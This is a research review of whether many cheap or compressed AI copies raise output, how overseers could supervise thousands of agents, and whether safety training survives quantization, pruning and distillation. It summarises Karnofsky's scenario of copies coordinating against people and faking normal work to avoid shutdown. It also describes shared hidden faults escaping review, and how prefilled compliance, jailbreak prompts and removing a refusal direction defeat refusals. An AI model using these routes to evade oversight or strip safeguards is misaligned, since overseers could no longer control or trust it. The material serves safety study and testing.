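Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* that doubling an AI company's chips should more than double its output. Let T be the compute spent on training a model and I the compute spent on running it. They assume that twice as many copies produce twice as much, so output is proportional to I. They also assume that a developer can divide training compute by x, multiply inference compute by x^c, and get the same output. Setting x equal to T gives

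f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c) ∝ I · T^c

In Epoch's rough trade-off, a tenfold increase in training compute can replace a tenfold increase in inference compute, so c is about 1. A company that starts with 10²⁶ FLOP each for training and inference can double its output by doubling inference compute and running twice as many copies. If it also doubles training compute, each copy gets more done with the same inference compute, and output rises fourfold for twice the total compute. In a simple model where AI also makes the chips, growth keeps accelerating because more chips allow both more copies and better ones.

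In the formula, with c = 1 and a fixed total, output is highest when training and inference get equal shares. So a company that runs a great many copies of a badly trained model would do worse than one that spends more on training.

Critics can object to the first assumption, that output grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI concedes in its estimate of OpenAI's workforce that people can do many tasks that AI models cannot do with any amount of inference compute. Extra copies don't help with such tasks, just as ten people who can't read Japanese can't translate it together. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models, including the top two on its capability index, on real work from its office, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

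Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the trade-off they rely on has a limited range, and they set aside the fall in prices that a large increase in output would cause. Their argument is therefore strongest for work that a model already does well and that divides into separate pieces. Even for such work, the same millions of workers could matter more in one field than across the economy. Epoch points out that 7 million is small compared with the world's workforce but far more than the number of AI researchers.

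### Ten students against one teacher

A simple calculation shows when using many students can make up for their lower reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that a teacher gets 99 percent of steps right, a student gets 97 percent, one mistake ruins the task, and ten students cost as much as one teacher. The calculation also assumes that the students' mistakes are independent.

| Steps in the task | Teacher finishes | One student finishes | At least one of ten students finishes | Tasks finished if ten students take one each |
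|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 22% | 91% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.02 |

At 50 steps, the students are the better buy. They are more likely than the teacher to solve a task they all try, and if they work on ten different tasks, they finish 2.2 on average, compared with the teacher's 0.6. The advantage disappears at about 103 steps when they all try the same task, and at about 113 when they work separately. Matching one teacher would take 64 students at 200 steps, at more than six times the cost, and about 27,000 students at 500 steps.

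The required number grows this fast because each additional step multiplies the student's disadvantage. Making ten times as many attempts gives a fixed benefit, so the disadvantage will always outweigh it on a long enough task.

Checking the students' work at each step greatly improves their results. Suppose two students attempt each step, and a reliable checker picks a correct attempt if there is one. Both students fail on only 0.09 percent of steps (0.03 × 0.03), so together they finish 84 percent of 200-step tasks for a fifth of the teacher's price, not counting the checker. Software with good automatic tests comes closer to having such a checker than a business plan whose faults appear only a year later.

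### Recognizing the right answer

At least one of the ten students finishes a 50-step task 91 percent of the time, but someone still has to identify the right answer. Picking one at random gives 22 percent, the same as a single student. Taking the most common answer works if mistakes rarely lead to the same wrong result. If no two wrong answers agree, the right answer appears at least twice, and is therefore the most common, about 68 percent of the time, which is better than the teacher. But a wrong answer that several students share can outnumber the right one, and on open-ended work it's possible that none of the answers will match.

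An imperfect checker does much more harm on long tasks. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 10 percent of the wrong ones. On the 50-step task, about three quarters of accepted answers are right. On the 200-step task, right answers are so rare that about 44 of every 45 accepted answers are wrong. Running more students produces more accepted answers but doesn't change that proportion.

The gain also shrinks if the students fail on the same tasks, as they may if they learned from the same teacher. The students would still average 22 percent at 50 steps if half the tasks contained something no student could handle and each student finished 44 percent of the rest. But at least one of ten would then succeed on only 50 percent of tasks instead of 91, and the single teacher would be the better choice.

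The evidence on parallel attempts is most encouraging where a program can score the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine instances of Claude, Anthropic's model, worked on an AI safety problem. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. But if the researchers worked a normal week, the agents had roughly ten times as many working hours. The demonstration also compared AI with people, so it doesn't show how nine agents compare with one, or how small models compare with a large one.

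### Small models as agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that most of an agent's work doesn't need a large model. It counts a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion weights. An agent spends much of its time on narrow, repeated jobs, such as filling in the fields that a tool requires. A small model trained for a single format may even do these jobs more dependably than a general model that handles several. Developers can also record what a large model does in these jobs and use the records to train a small model to replace it.

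By one estimate, serving a model with 7 billion weights involves a tenth to a thirtieth of the delay, energy and FLOP of serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Prices don't always differ as much. The two Llama 3 models that Erdil compared differed in price by a factor of only four and a half.

Belcak and colleagues' evidence for the ability of small models is mixed. In one of their best examples, an 8-billion-weight model from Salesforce beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at using tools, which supports their claim about narrow jobs. But several other comparisons are with much older large models, including one in which a small model matched 70-billion-weight models from two years before. These show that small models improve quickly, but not that a small model can replace a large one of the same age. Belcak and colleagues also present the opposing view, that a larger model will always understand language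 better than a small one of the same age. Their position paper relies on other groups' benchmarks and does not test many small agents against one large agent on the same budget.

Using both sizes together avoids much of the dispute. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default and large ones for difficult reasoning, long documents and safety-critical decisions. If the student is as reliable as the teacher on 150 routine steps of the earlier 200-step task and leaves the other 50 to the teacher, the pair completes the task 13 percent of the time, the same as the teacher alone, for about a third of the price. The saving depends on knowing in advance which steps are routine.

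Actual prices allow fewer attempts than the ten in the example. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 cost $30, or 7.5 times as much. Kimi is not a compressed GPT-5.5, and it scored 8 points lower on Epoch's capability index, about level with GPT-5 from the previous August. Providers also charge for the text an agent reads. When Epoch included those charges, $300 bought about 25 million output tokens from Kimi or 5 million from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a ratio of five.

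If five students cost as much as one teacher, the chance that at least one student finishes the 50-step task is 71 percent instead of 91, and the teacher becomes the better choice beyond about 65 steps. Profit also accounts for part of the price gap. Epoch guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges while Kimi's developer sells nearly at cost, so GPT-5.5 may cost less than four times as much to run as Kimi. An AI company that runs its own large model pays the running cost rather than the market price, so it has less reason than its customers to switch to a cheaper model.

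### Thirty thousand agents at one company

AI companies already run large populations of agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If each wrote 100 tokens per second, together they would write 3 million tokens per second, a little over 1 percent of Epoch's 2025 estimate for OpenAI.

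The number has probably grown since. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about once a month. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives nearly the same recent rate for the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents.

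Anthropic's research has sped up much less. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data and concluded that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two figures cover different periods, and extra agents use up computing power that research needs for experiments. But a twofold gain from so many more agents fits the objection that adding agents can't make up for a lack of ability. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

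## Three views on overseeing a population of copies

A company that runs 30,000 agents at once, as Anthropic did in August 2026, needs a way to supervise them. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether cheap copies make supervision easier or harder, and some want to use the copies as supervisors. The main arguments date from 2018 to 2022, before companies ran this many agents, so they relied heavily on prediction.

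### Many narrow copies are easier to oversee

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very capable AI need not take the form of one general agent with goals of its own. Developers could instead build many separate systems that each provide a service, such as translation or spacecraft design, and combine them as needed. Applied to cheap copies, the argument goes like this:

1. Most useful work divides into bounded tasks, and no task needs every ability that an AI system could have.
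2. Unused abilities cost memory and computation, so developers who optimize a system hard for one task will strip them out.
3. Developers also control what information reaches each system, even if they don't understand its internal workings.
4. Testers can examine each system separately, and a test of one set of weights covers every instance of it.
5. Systems with different training, information and roles have trouble colluding, so some can check the others.
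6. Therefore people can oversee a population of narrow systems more easily than one general system that does the same work.

Drexler compares the effect of optimization to vehicle design, where there is a trade-off between speed and passenger capacity. A narrow system can still be capable and knowledgeable. A good translation system needs to know something about sport, chemistry and history, and Drexler accepts that it might become better than any human translator. He wants to limit its job to translating text.

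He also suggests monitoring which services a system uses. A system that organizes food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it started using a service for synthesizing neurotoxins, a monitor could flag this without anyone interpreting the network's internal calculations.

Drexler lists distillation among the ways to limit how much information a system holds. He thinks this could work even if the developer's most powerful model were untrustworthy. The developer could use that model to build much more compact systems, then select those with the shortest description that still do the job. A vision system that helps steer a car doesn't need information about that purpose, so a compact one would leave it out, along with anything else it might use to form a dangerous plan.

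This argument applies much better to a student trained for one task than to a 4-bit copy of a general model, because people who quantize a model usually want to keep all its abilities. Belcak and colleagues more recently argued for small models mainly because of cost and dependability, but their argument leads to much the same design.

Drexler doesn't claim to have solved the problem of control. He expects services to interact in unintended ways quite often, and points out that people could use them to build the kind of general agent he wants to avoid. He thinks large numbers make collusion harder, but shared histories and repeated dealings make it easier. By these criteria, collusion among a thousand instances of one student would be harder because there are so many of them, but easier because they all have the same training. His safest arrangement uses systems that retain nothing after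 answering a question, whereas an agent in a 200-turn programming session retains what it has done.

### More copies are harder to oversee

The opposing case combines several people's arguments:

1. Running a model costs so much less than training it that whoever trains one can run an enormous number of copies.
2. People can review only so much, and they review less carefully as they come to rely on the system.
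3. Instances of one file share every flaw in its weights.
4. Instances can act together, so a group may do things that no test of a single instance would reveal.
5. Making another variant takes much less work than testing it.
6. Therefore oversight weakens as the population grows, even if no copy becomes more capable.

The best-known numbers come from Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He imagined the first AI system that can do any job a person can do remotely by computer. By his estimate, the computing power that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was far smaller, at 7 million workers. But Karnofsky expected the copies to multiply. They could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run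 more copies on the hardware they had, which is also the purpose of compression.

Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate against people, and left aside why they would. He claimed that they would then not need superhuman intelligence, because their numbers and resources would be enough. He answered the objection that people could switch off the servers by saying that the copies might persuade human allies to rent other servers, or fake normal work while doing something else. He also doubted that rival companies' AI systems would keep each other in check, since they might coordinate too. Someone who thinks copies would never coordinate like this can accept all his numbers and still reject his conclusion.

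The argument about attention holds even if none of the copies are hostile. Epoch AI puts human thought at 380 words a minute, so an agent that writes 100 tokens per second produces text about 12 times as fast as a person thinks. Just reading the output of 30,000 such agents would keep 360,000 people busy.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that even one agent can be too much for its user to oversee. The user has to follow its plan, choice of tools and reasoning while trying to do their own work. Agents ask for permission so often that people stop looking closely at what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. People also tend to accept automated suggestions even when they are wrong.

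Practice doesn't necessarily help, because people who delegate more do less of the work themselves and may get worse at noticing mistakes. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator of a very capable system is the least prepared to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could also affect later models, since developers often train models on human feedback. They wrote a position paper, and much of the research it draws on concerns chatbots and older kinds of automation, not large groups of agents.

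Copies of the same model are efficient to test because they are alike, but this also makes a flaw dangerous because they all share it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, described an extreme case in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. If one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three leading models, he counts about ten minds, whose values would direct everything the copies do.

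Suppose a model has a flaw that one message in a million triggers. A test with 100,000 typical messages has about a 10 percent chance of triggering it. At the 4 billion messages a day that Epoch AI estimated for ChatGPT, the flaw would show up 4,000 times a day.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation that runs every agent in a system can impose controls on the whole system. When agents from several organisations interact, failures can arise between them that no single organisation's controls cover. On the open internet, there may be no common authority. Reid and colleagues also warn that a population of agents could acquire abilities that none of its members has. Cheap models make populations of agents from different organisations more likely, because more organisations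 can afford to run them.

Von Rad and colleagues pruned an 8-billion-weight model with Wanda in 41 seconds. Five compression methods, each applied at three levels of severity and with two sets of calibration data, would produce 30 variants of a single model. According to Mitchell and colleagues, most organisations that deploy agents can't afford to test multi-step behaviour thoroughly even once. Making a variant therefore seems to take far fewer resources than testing it thoroughly, but this doesn't establish how many untested variants people actually use.

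Regulation also tends to be written for one fixed system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the European Union's AI Act is implicitly written for systems with clear boundaries when they enter use and fairly stable risks afterwards. They think this approach suits agents badly, as do only occasional checks by regulators. They write about agents in general, but compression adds to the difficulty because a customer who compresses a model after its assessment is no longer using quite the model that was assessed.

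### Copies can help people supervise

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, began with work that nobody can judge alone, such as designing economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. They proposed giving the human supervisor several copies of the model to work with, then training the model to match what the group produces. The scheme is usually called iterated distillation and amplification. Its argument is:

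1. A person who can question several copies of a model can solve harder problems than one copy can alone.
2. The person decides what to ask and how to combine the replies, which carries their intentions into the final answer.
3. A student that learns to give the same final answers acquires the group's ability and the person's intentions.
4. The person can then work with copies of this better student and repeat the process.
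5. Therefore cheap copies let people train and supervise models whose work they couldn't judge unaided.

Distillation here doesn't have to shrink the model. The teacher consists of a person and several copies of the student, so it is better than the student alone, much as the teacher in self-distillation is the student with extra help. According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, the hope is that the finished system will perform as well as the best alternatives and remain aligned with its user's interests. Any parts that aren't learned, such as search software, would also have to preserve that alignment.

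### One round, and how it can go wrong

Suppose a company wants to know the biggest risks in a hundred-page engineering design. The current student can answer questions about a few pages, but not about the whole document, and the supervisor can't read it all.

The supervisor breaks the question into ten smaller ones, such as what happens if a particular pump fails, gives each to a copy of the student, then weighs the replies and writes an answer. A person would be too slow to produce all the training examples this way, so a second model learns to imitate the supervisor's decisions from records of this work. This imitation supervisor then works with copies of the student on many more questions. The student trains on the questions and final answers, without the steps in between, until it can directly answer questions that used to take the whole group.

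If the first student matches one person working alone, the second should match a person with ten helpers, or 11 people in total. The third should match 111 people and the fourth 1,111. Christiano and colleagues write that the result would ideally approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the supervisor.

All this depends on the student learning what the supervisor wants, but training checks only whether its answers match the supervisor's. Suppose the student has learned to report the risks that the supervisor usually recognizes, instead of all the serious ones. At first, its answers are the same either way. In a later round, the supervisor asks ten copies about parts of the design that the supervisor hasn't read, and every copy leaves out an unfamiliar danger. Because the copies agree, the supervisor has no reason to look further, and the next student trains on the incomplete answer.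 The imitation supervisor can fail similarly if it learns a person's usual questions but not the reasons for asking them.

To estimate how quickly faults could spread, suppose each round of training introduces a new fault that spoils 1 percent of the student's answers. The supervisor asks ten questions each time, and one spoiled reply ruins the final answer unless the supervisor catches and corrects it.

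| Spoiled replies that the supervisor catches | Answers spoiled, 1st student | 2nd student | 3rd student | 4th student | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 67% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 80% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 13% | 84% |
| 95% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2% |

With ten questions per answer, the supervisor has to catch more than about nine in ten spoiled replies to keep the problem small. This assumes that the copies go wrong independently. If they all go wrong on the same questions, they ruin fewer answers, but the supervisor loses the disagreements that might have revealed the fault.

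*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an extra safeguard. Whenever the student's training target changes, the supervisor also inspects the student, again with the help of copies. But those copies have the same weights as the student, so they may miss a fault they share with it.

Christiano and colleagues tested their method only on toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program in place of the person. The student learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but they acknowledged that the result doesn't show whether people can break up real work in the same way. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and wrote that it had "a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces".

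### Where the three views part

The arguments partly concern different populations. Drexler has narrow specialists in mind, Karnofsky imagines copies that can do any remote job, and Christiano's copies work under a person's direction. How far each argument applies to the compressed and distilled models that people actually run depends on five questions:

1. **Does safety training survive compression?** If it does, tests of the original model tell overseers a good deal about its variants. Otherwise, every variant needs its own tests, and the number of variants becomes a serious problem.
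2. **What does a student inherit without anyone noticing?** Drexler expects a compact system to lose whatever its task doesn't require, while Christiano needs the student to keep the supervisor's intentions. Both would be in trouble if students picked up their teachers' faults from harmless-looking data.
3. **Are smaller models easier to monitor?** They may be worse at hiding misbehaviour, but they may also write reasoning that tells a monitor less about what they will do.
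4. **Can review keep up, and do copies fail together?** People can't read everything that thousands of agents write. They can use other models as reviewers, but this helps much less if the reviewers make the same mistakes as the agents.
5. **Who makes the student?** Drexler and Christiano both rely on a developer who chooses the training data and wants the safeguards to work. An outsider who distils a company's model without permission may not care about the safeguards at all.

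## Whether safety training survives compression

Late in a model's training, developers teach it to refuse harmful requests, using rounds much shorter than the first. If this training changes the weights only slightly, or depends on only a few of them, rounding or pruning could undo much of it while leaving average ability almost intact.

According to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, earlier research makes it plausible that rounding could turn a refusal into an answer. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that has already written "Sure, here is" is much more likely to carry on. Refusal also depends largely on a single direction in the model's activations, meaning a particular combination of intermediate values, and researchers can stop the model refusing by removing it. Suppose a model has a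 52 percent chance of opening its reply with "I can't" and a 48 percent chance of opening with "Sure". If rounding moves three points from "I can't" to "Sure", the most likely reply changes from a refusal to a full answer.

### Refusals after quantization

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports tests of six models with up to about 7 billion weights at various precisions, 51 combinations in all. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers improved or fell by no more than 2 points, but the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by at least 12 points. The refusal rate fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ for Llama 3.2 1B, by 23 and 21 for the 3B version, and by 16 and 12 for Mistral 7B.

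Kadadekar measured quality partly by how closely an answer resembled a reference text. The 1B Llama's score on this measure rose by more than 8 points after rounding, which suggests that its writing had changed a lot, so a broader test of ability might have caught the problem. The losses for the 3B Llama and Mistral are smaller but harder to dismiss, because their quality scores barely changed.

The format mattered as much as the number of bits. Q4_K_M is a roughly 4-bit format from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. In this format, refusal rates changed by no more than 3 points for any of the six models, as judged by another language model.

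In models with 3 to 4 billion weights, Kaya found that compression sometimes increased harmful responses and sometimes reduced them. One test made each model continue a reply whose first eight tokens already complied with a harmful request. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 18.0 percent of the time at 16 bits and 24.2 percent at 4 bits. The other test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around safety training. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 percent of these at 16 bits and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. Its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

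The two studies got different results for Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's AWQ version refused far fewer harmful requests than the original model, while Kaya's responded to jailbreaks about as often as the original. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used disguised ones, and the two versions were made with different software, so either could explain the difference. Their results agree on Q4_K_M, which produced no significant change in either of the two models Kaya tried it on.

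### Whether any disturbance would do the same

If refusal is simply fragile, any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding should weaken it. Kaya tested this by making versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B with artificial rounding errors. A weight of 0.234 that rounds to 0.2 has an error of −0.034. Kaya made one version with every error reversed, so that this weight would become 0.268, and others with half or twice the error. Six more versions of each model kept the overall size of the errors but either shuffled them among neighbouring weights or replaced them with random noise.

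The six random versions changed compliance very little on average (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama), but individual versions shifted it by several points in either direction. The real error made Qwen more compliant and Llama less compliant, roughly in proportion to the error's size. Reversing the error seemed to reverse the effect, but neither reversal was statistically significant on its own. Half the real error left Llama's predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged but made it 5.8 points less compliant.

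Small changes to the weights can therefore change refusal while average ability stays about the same, as the fragility explanation predicts. But noise did not generally weaken refusal. The effect depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs between compressed versions even at the same number of bits. Six random versions per model is a small sample, and in Llama the three shuffled versions changed behaviour about half as much, on average, as real rounding did.

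Attempts to find the damage inside the network have been less successful. Kadadekar picked out the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts and found that they had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. This was true both of versions that kept refusing and of those that stopped, so it doesn't predict which ones will fail. The refusal direction was also nearly the same in every quantized version. Kaya found that rounding shifted activations along this direction, even in some versions whose behaviour didn't change.

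### Safety, privacy and fairness by method

Von Rad and colleagues compared pruning, quantization and distillation on 30 datasets covering six kinds of reliability. Their safety score measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, refuses misuse, and avoids refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. As with their performance scores, 100 means the compressed model did as well as the original.

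| Model and method | Safety | Truthfulness | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | 98 | 91 | 68 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ | 84 | 93 | 77 | 97 | 92 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SmoothQuant | 102 | 91 | 70 | 98 | 88 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda, half removed | 101 | 89 | 85 | 84 | 95 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT, half removed | 101 | 92 | 71 | 93 | 82 | 96 |
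| Llama 3.1 8B, Minitron-Depth | 86 | 71 | 69 | 84 | 62 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Minitron-Width | 84 | 54 | 75 | 79 | 70 | 86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AWQ | 93 | 93 | 103 | 102 | 102 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GPTQ | 87 | 94 | 72 | 103 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SmoothQuant | 96 | 95 | 67 | 104 | 103 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Wanda, half removed | 77 | 94 | 58 | 97 | 108 | 98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SparseGPT, half removed | 78 | 97 | 67 | 96 | 105 | 100 |
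| Qwen 2.5 7B, Low-Rank Clone | 72 | 96 | 124 | 102 | 95 | 95 |

GPTQ lowered safety in both models, although they kept more than 99 percent of their scores on knowledge tests. The distilled models did worse. Scores for both Minitron versions fell on every measure, and Low-Rank Clone had the lowest safety score in the table. Across all 17 combinations tested, including the 2:4 pruned models, safety was almost uncorrelated with retained performance (rank correlation −0.04). Truthfulness, robustness and ethics were correlated with retained performance, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90.

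Pruning appears to leave Llama's safety intact, but this may be partly because a damaged model gets credit for not writing instructions for a crime when it can no longer write usable ones. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that automatic classifiers often rated the garbled text of badly pruned models as harmless. The same problem may explain why Qwen, pruned with Wanda, had a safety score of 77 when the zeros could fall anywhere and 89 with the stricter 2:4 pattern, which damaged its reasoning much more.

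Lin and colleagues are more positive about quantization, though they did not measure refusals. In their tests, 4-bit rounding lowered the average score of models with at least 1.5 billion weights by less than 2 points. Removing half the weights with Wanda lowered the average by 6 points for Gemma 7B, 4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2 points for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's robustness score fell by more than 10 points. Their GPTQ results for ethics and robustness agree with those of von Rad and colleagues.

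The fairness results are harder to reconcile. For Qwen 2.5 7B with GPTQ, Lin and colleagues report a slight rise, from 28.3 to 29.2 percent, while von Rad and colleagues report 72 percent retention. Both groups used versions of the same benchmark, but Lin and colleagues average the raw scores, whereas von Rad and colleagues average the percentage of each score retained. If one of three scores fell from 4 percent to 1 percent and the others stayed the same, the average raw score would fall by 1 point, while average retention would drop to 75 percent. The difference in scoring could explain part of the gap.

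Lin and colleagues prefer quantized larger models to small ones trained from scratch, based on results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It scored 63 to 64 percent at 4 bits, compared with 45 to 52 percent for four models with about half a billion weights or fewer. But the advantage doesn't grow steadily with size. Qwen2.5-7B scored only about 55 percent at 4 bits, mainly because its fairness score was already less than half the 1.5B model's before quantization.

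### Bias after rounding and pruning

Some of the best evidence on bias comes from two studies of BBQ, a test that asks questions such as which of two people did something wrong without giving enough information to answer. The right answer is always that nobody can tell. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), Rath and Maliakkal asked each of 12,148 questions five times at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. They used the same questions in their pruning study. The table shows how often a compressed model gave at least one stereotyped answer to a question on which the original had given none.

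| Share of questions newly biased (%) | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Wanda, 30% removed | Wanda, 50% removed | Wanda, 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 | 6.7 | 41.1 | 55.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 3.4 | 21.1 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.3 | 1.3 | 58.8 |

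These percentages overstate the overall harm, because a question to which the original model gave no stereotyped answers can only get worse. On questions where the original almost always chose the stereotype, the 3-bit versions chose it less often (71 percent of the time, down from 96). Averaged over the three quantized models, the overall share of stereotyped answers still rose from 17.5 percent at 16 bits to 24.2 percent at 3 bits, while the share of correct "can't tell" answers fell from 76 to 63 percent.

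Mistral is the clearest case of hidden damage from pruning. After Wanda removed half its weights, its perplexity barely rose, but its share of stereotyped answers went from 28 to 52 percent, above the 33 percent expected from guessing among the three options. Gemma, with 70 percent of its weights removed, gave stereotyped answers 33 percent of the time, the same as guessing, and its perplexity rose more than sevenfold. That looks more like a general breakdown than a return of prejudice.

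Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized variants on 13 datasets. Up to 21 percent of responses flipped between biased and unbiased after quantization, even where the average score did not change significantly. Responses the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, and 4-bit models changed 4 to 6 times as much as 8-bit models. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6 percent for some social groups and improved by as much as 14.1 percent for others. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

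Unlike Rath and Maliakkal, Hua and colleagues found no general increase in bias. Precision probably explains much of the difference, since Hua and colleagues went no lower than 4 bits and Rath and Maliakkal saw the large increases at 3. Hua and colleagues' highest flip rate comes from open-ended conversations, which they scored with an automatic classifier that was imprecise on two of their other datasets.

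A newer and larger model held up much better. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B compressed to as little as about 1.1 bits per weight. At that size, it still refused about 98 percent of directly harmful requests and answered about 97 percent of BBQ questions correctly. On open-ended questions, however, an independent judge model found that 26.6 percent of its answers introduced a stereotype, compared with 23.8 percent for the 4-bit version, so compression made little difference. A weaker judge from the same family as the tested model reported a rise from 4.2 to 7.8 percent. Ferrara treats any increase with compression as provisional and suggests the model may have seen questions like those in BBQ during training.

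No model family is reliably the safest choice. Qwen2.5 7B showed the least new bias after quantization, but it lost about a quarter of its safety score when von Rad and colleagues pruned it, while Llama's score barely changed.

### Shorter reasoning and distilled students

Developers can also make a reasoning model cheaper to run by training it to write less before it answers. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this with 400 harmful requests. Qwen3-8B responded safely to 68.8 percent of them, but to only 58 to 59 percent after training with L1, which uses reinforcement learning to shorten reasoning. L1 training also raised the share of harmful tool-use tasks the model completed from 55.5 to about 62 percent, though it slightly improved accuracy on questions in 29 languages.

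Telling the model to be concise lowered its rate of safe responses to 63.0 percent, with no change to its weights. Shorter reasoning may therefore account for part of the loss, perhaps because it leaves less room to identify a request's purpose. But the same instruction slightly reduced the number of harmful tool tasks the model completed, so brevity doesn't always make a model less safe. A larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, fell by 10 points after a different kind of shortening.

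The same tests included students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, before any shortening. The student with 1.5 billion weights responded safely to 18.3 percent of the harmful requests. The one with 7 billion, which scored 55.5 percent on the AIME mathematics exam, responded safely to 30.5 percent. The 8-billion-weight student, trained from a later version of R1, reached 71.5 percent and is also much better at mathematics, so a small model can both reason well and refuse harmful requests.

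These figures don't show that distillation removed the refusals, because Zeng and colleagues did not report scores for R1 or for the models the students started from. The students also differ in size, starting model and training data. But a student can learn to refuse from its teacher's answers only if some of those answers are refusals, and a collection of solved mathematics problems contains very few.

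### Keeping or restoring the safeguards

Training for safety and efficiency together seems to help. Zeng and colleagues used a form of preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and marks one as better, with both safe behaviour and short reasoning among the aims. It shortened the text by 19.3 percent across the reasoning tests. Qwen3-8B still responded safely to 65.0 percent of the harmful requests, a loss of about 15 safe responses out of 400, compared with about 40 with L1. The two R1 students they tested became safer, with the share of safe responses rising from 71.5 to 82.2 percent for the 8-billion-weight model and from 30.5 to 34.8 percent for the 7-billion-weight one.

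Ordinary distillation can also improve some of these qualities. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the 7B model on general instructions, and its scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness all rose by 1 to 2.5 points. They tested only one student, which already had safety training, and did not test refusals.

For quantization, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes protecting the weights that matter most for fairness and safety. This makes sense if safety depends on a few weights. Kadadekar's results are a reason for caution, because extra rounding error in the neurons most associated with safety did not distinguish the versions that failed from those that didn't.

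### Testing each variant

A safety test of the original model doesn't show that a compressed version is safe, and neither does a test of another version with the same number of bits. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, because none of the 8-bit versions differed significantly from the original after correction for multiple tests. At 4 bits, the only safe course is to test the file that people will run and compare it with the original on the same prompts.

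Such a test needs enough prompts to separate a real shift from random flips. Even at 8 bits, Kaya found that between 3 and 10 percent of individual judgments changed, though the overall rate barely moved. If compression changes the outcome on 15 percent of prompts, the margin of error on the difference between the refusal rates before and after compression is about 7.5 points with 100 prompts and just under 4 points with 400, so a test with 100 prompts could easily miss a 5-point fall in refusals.

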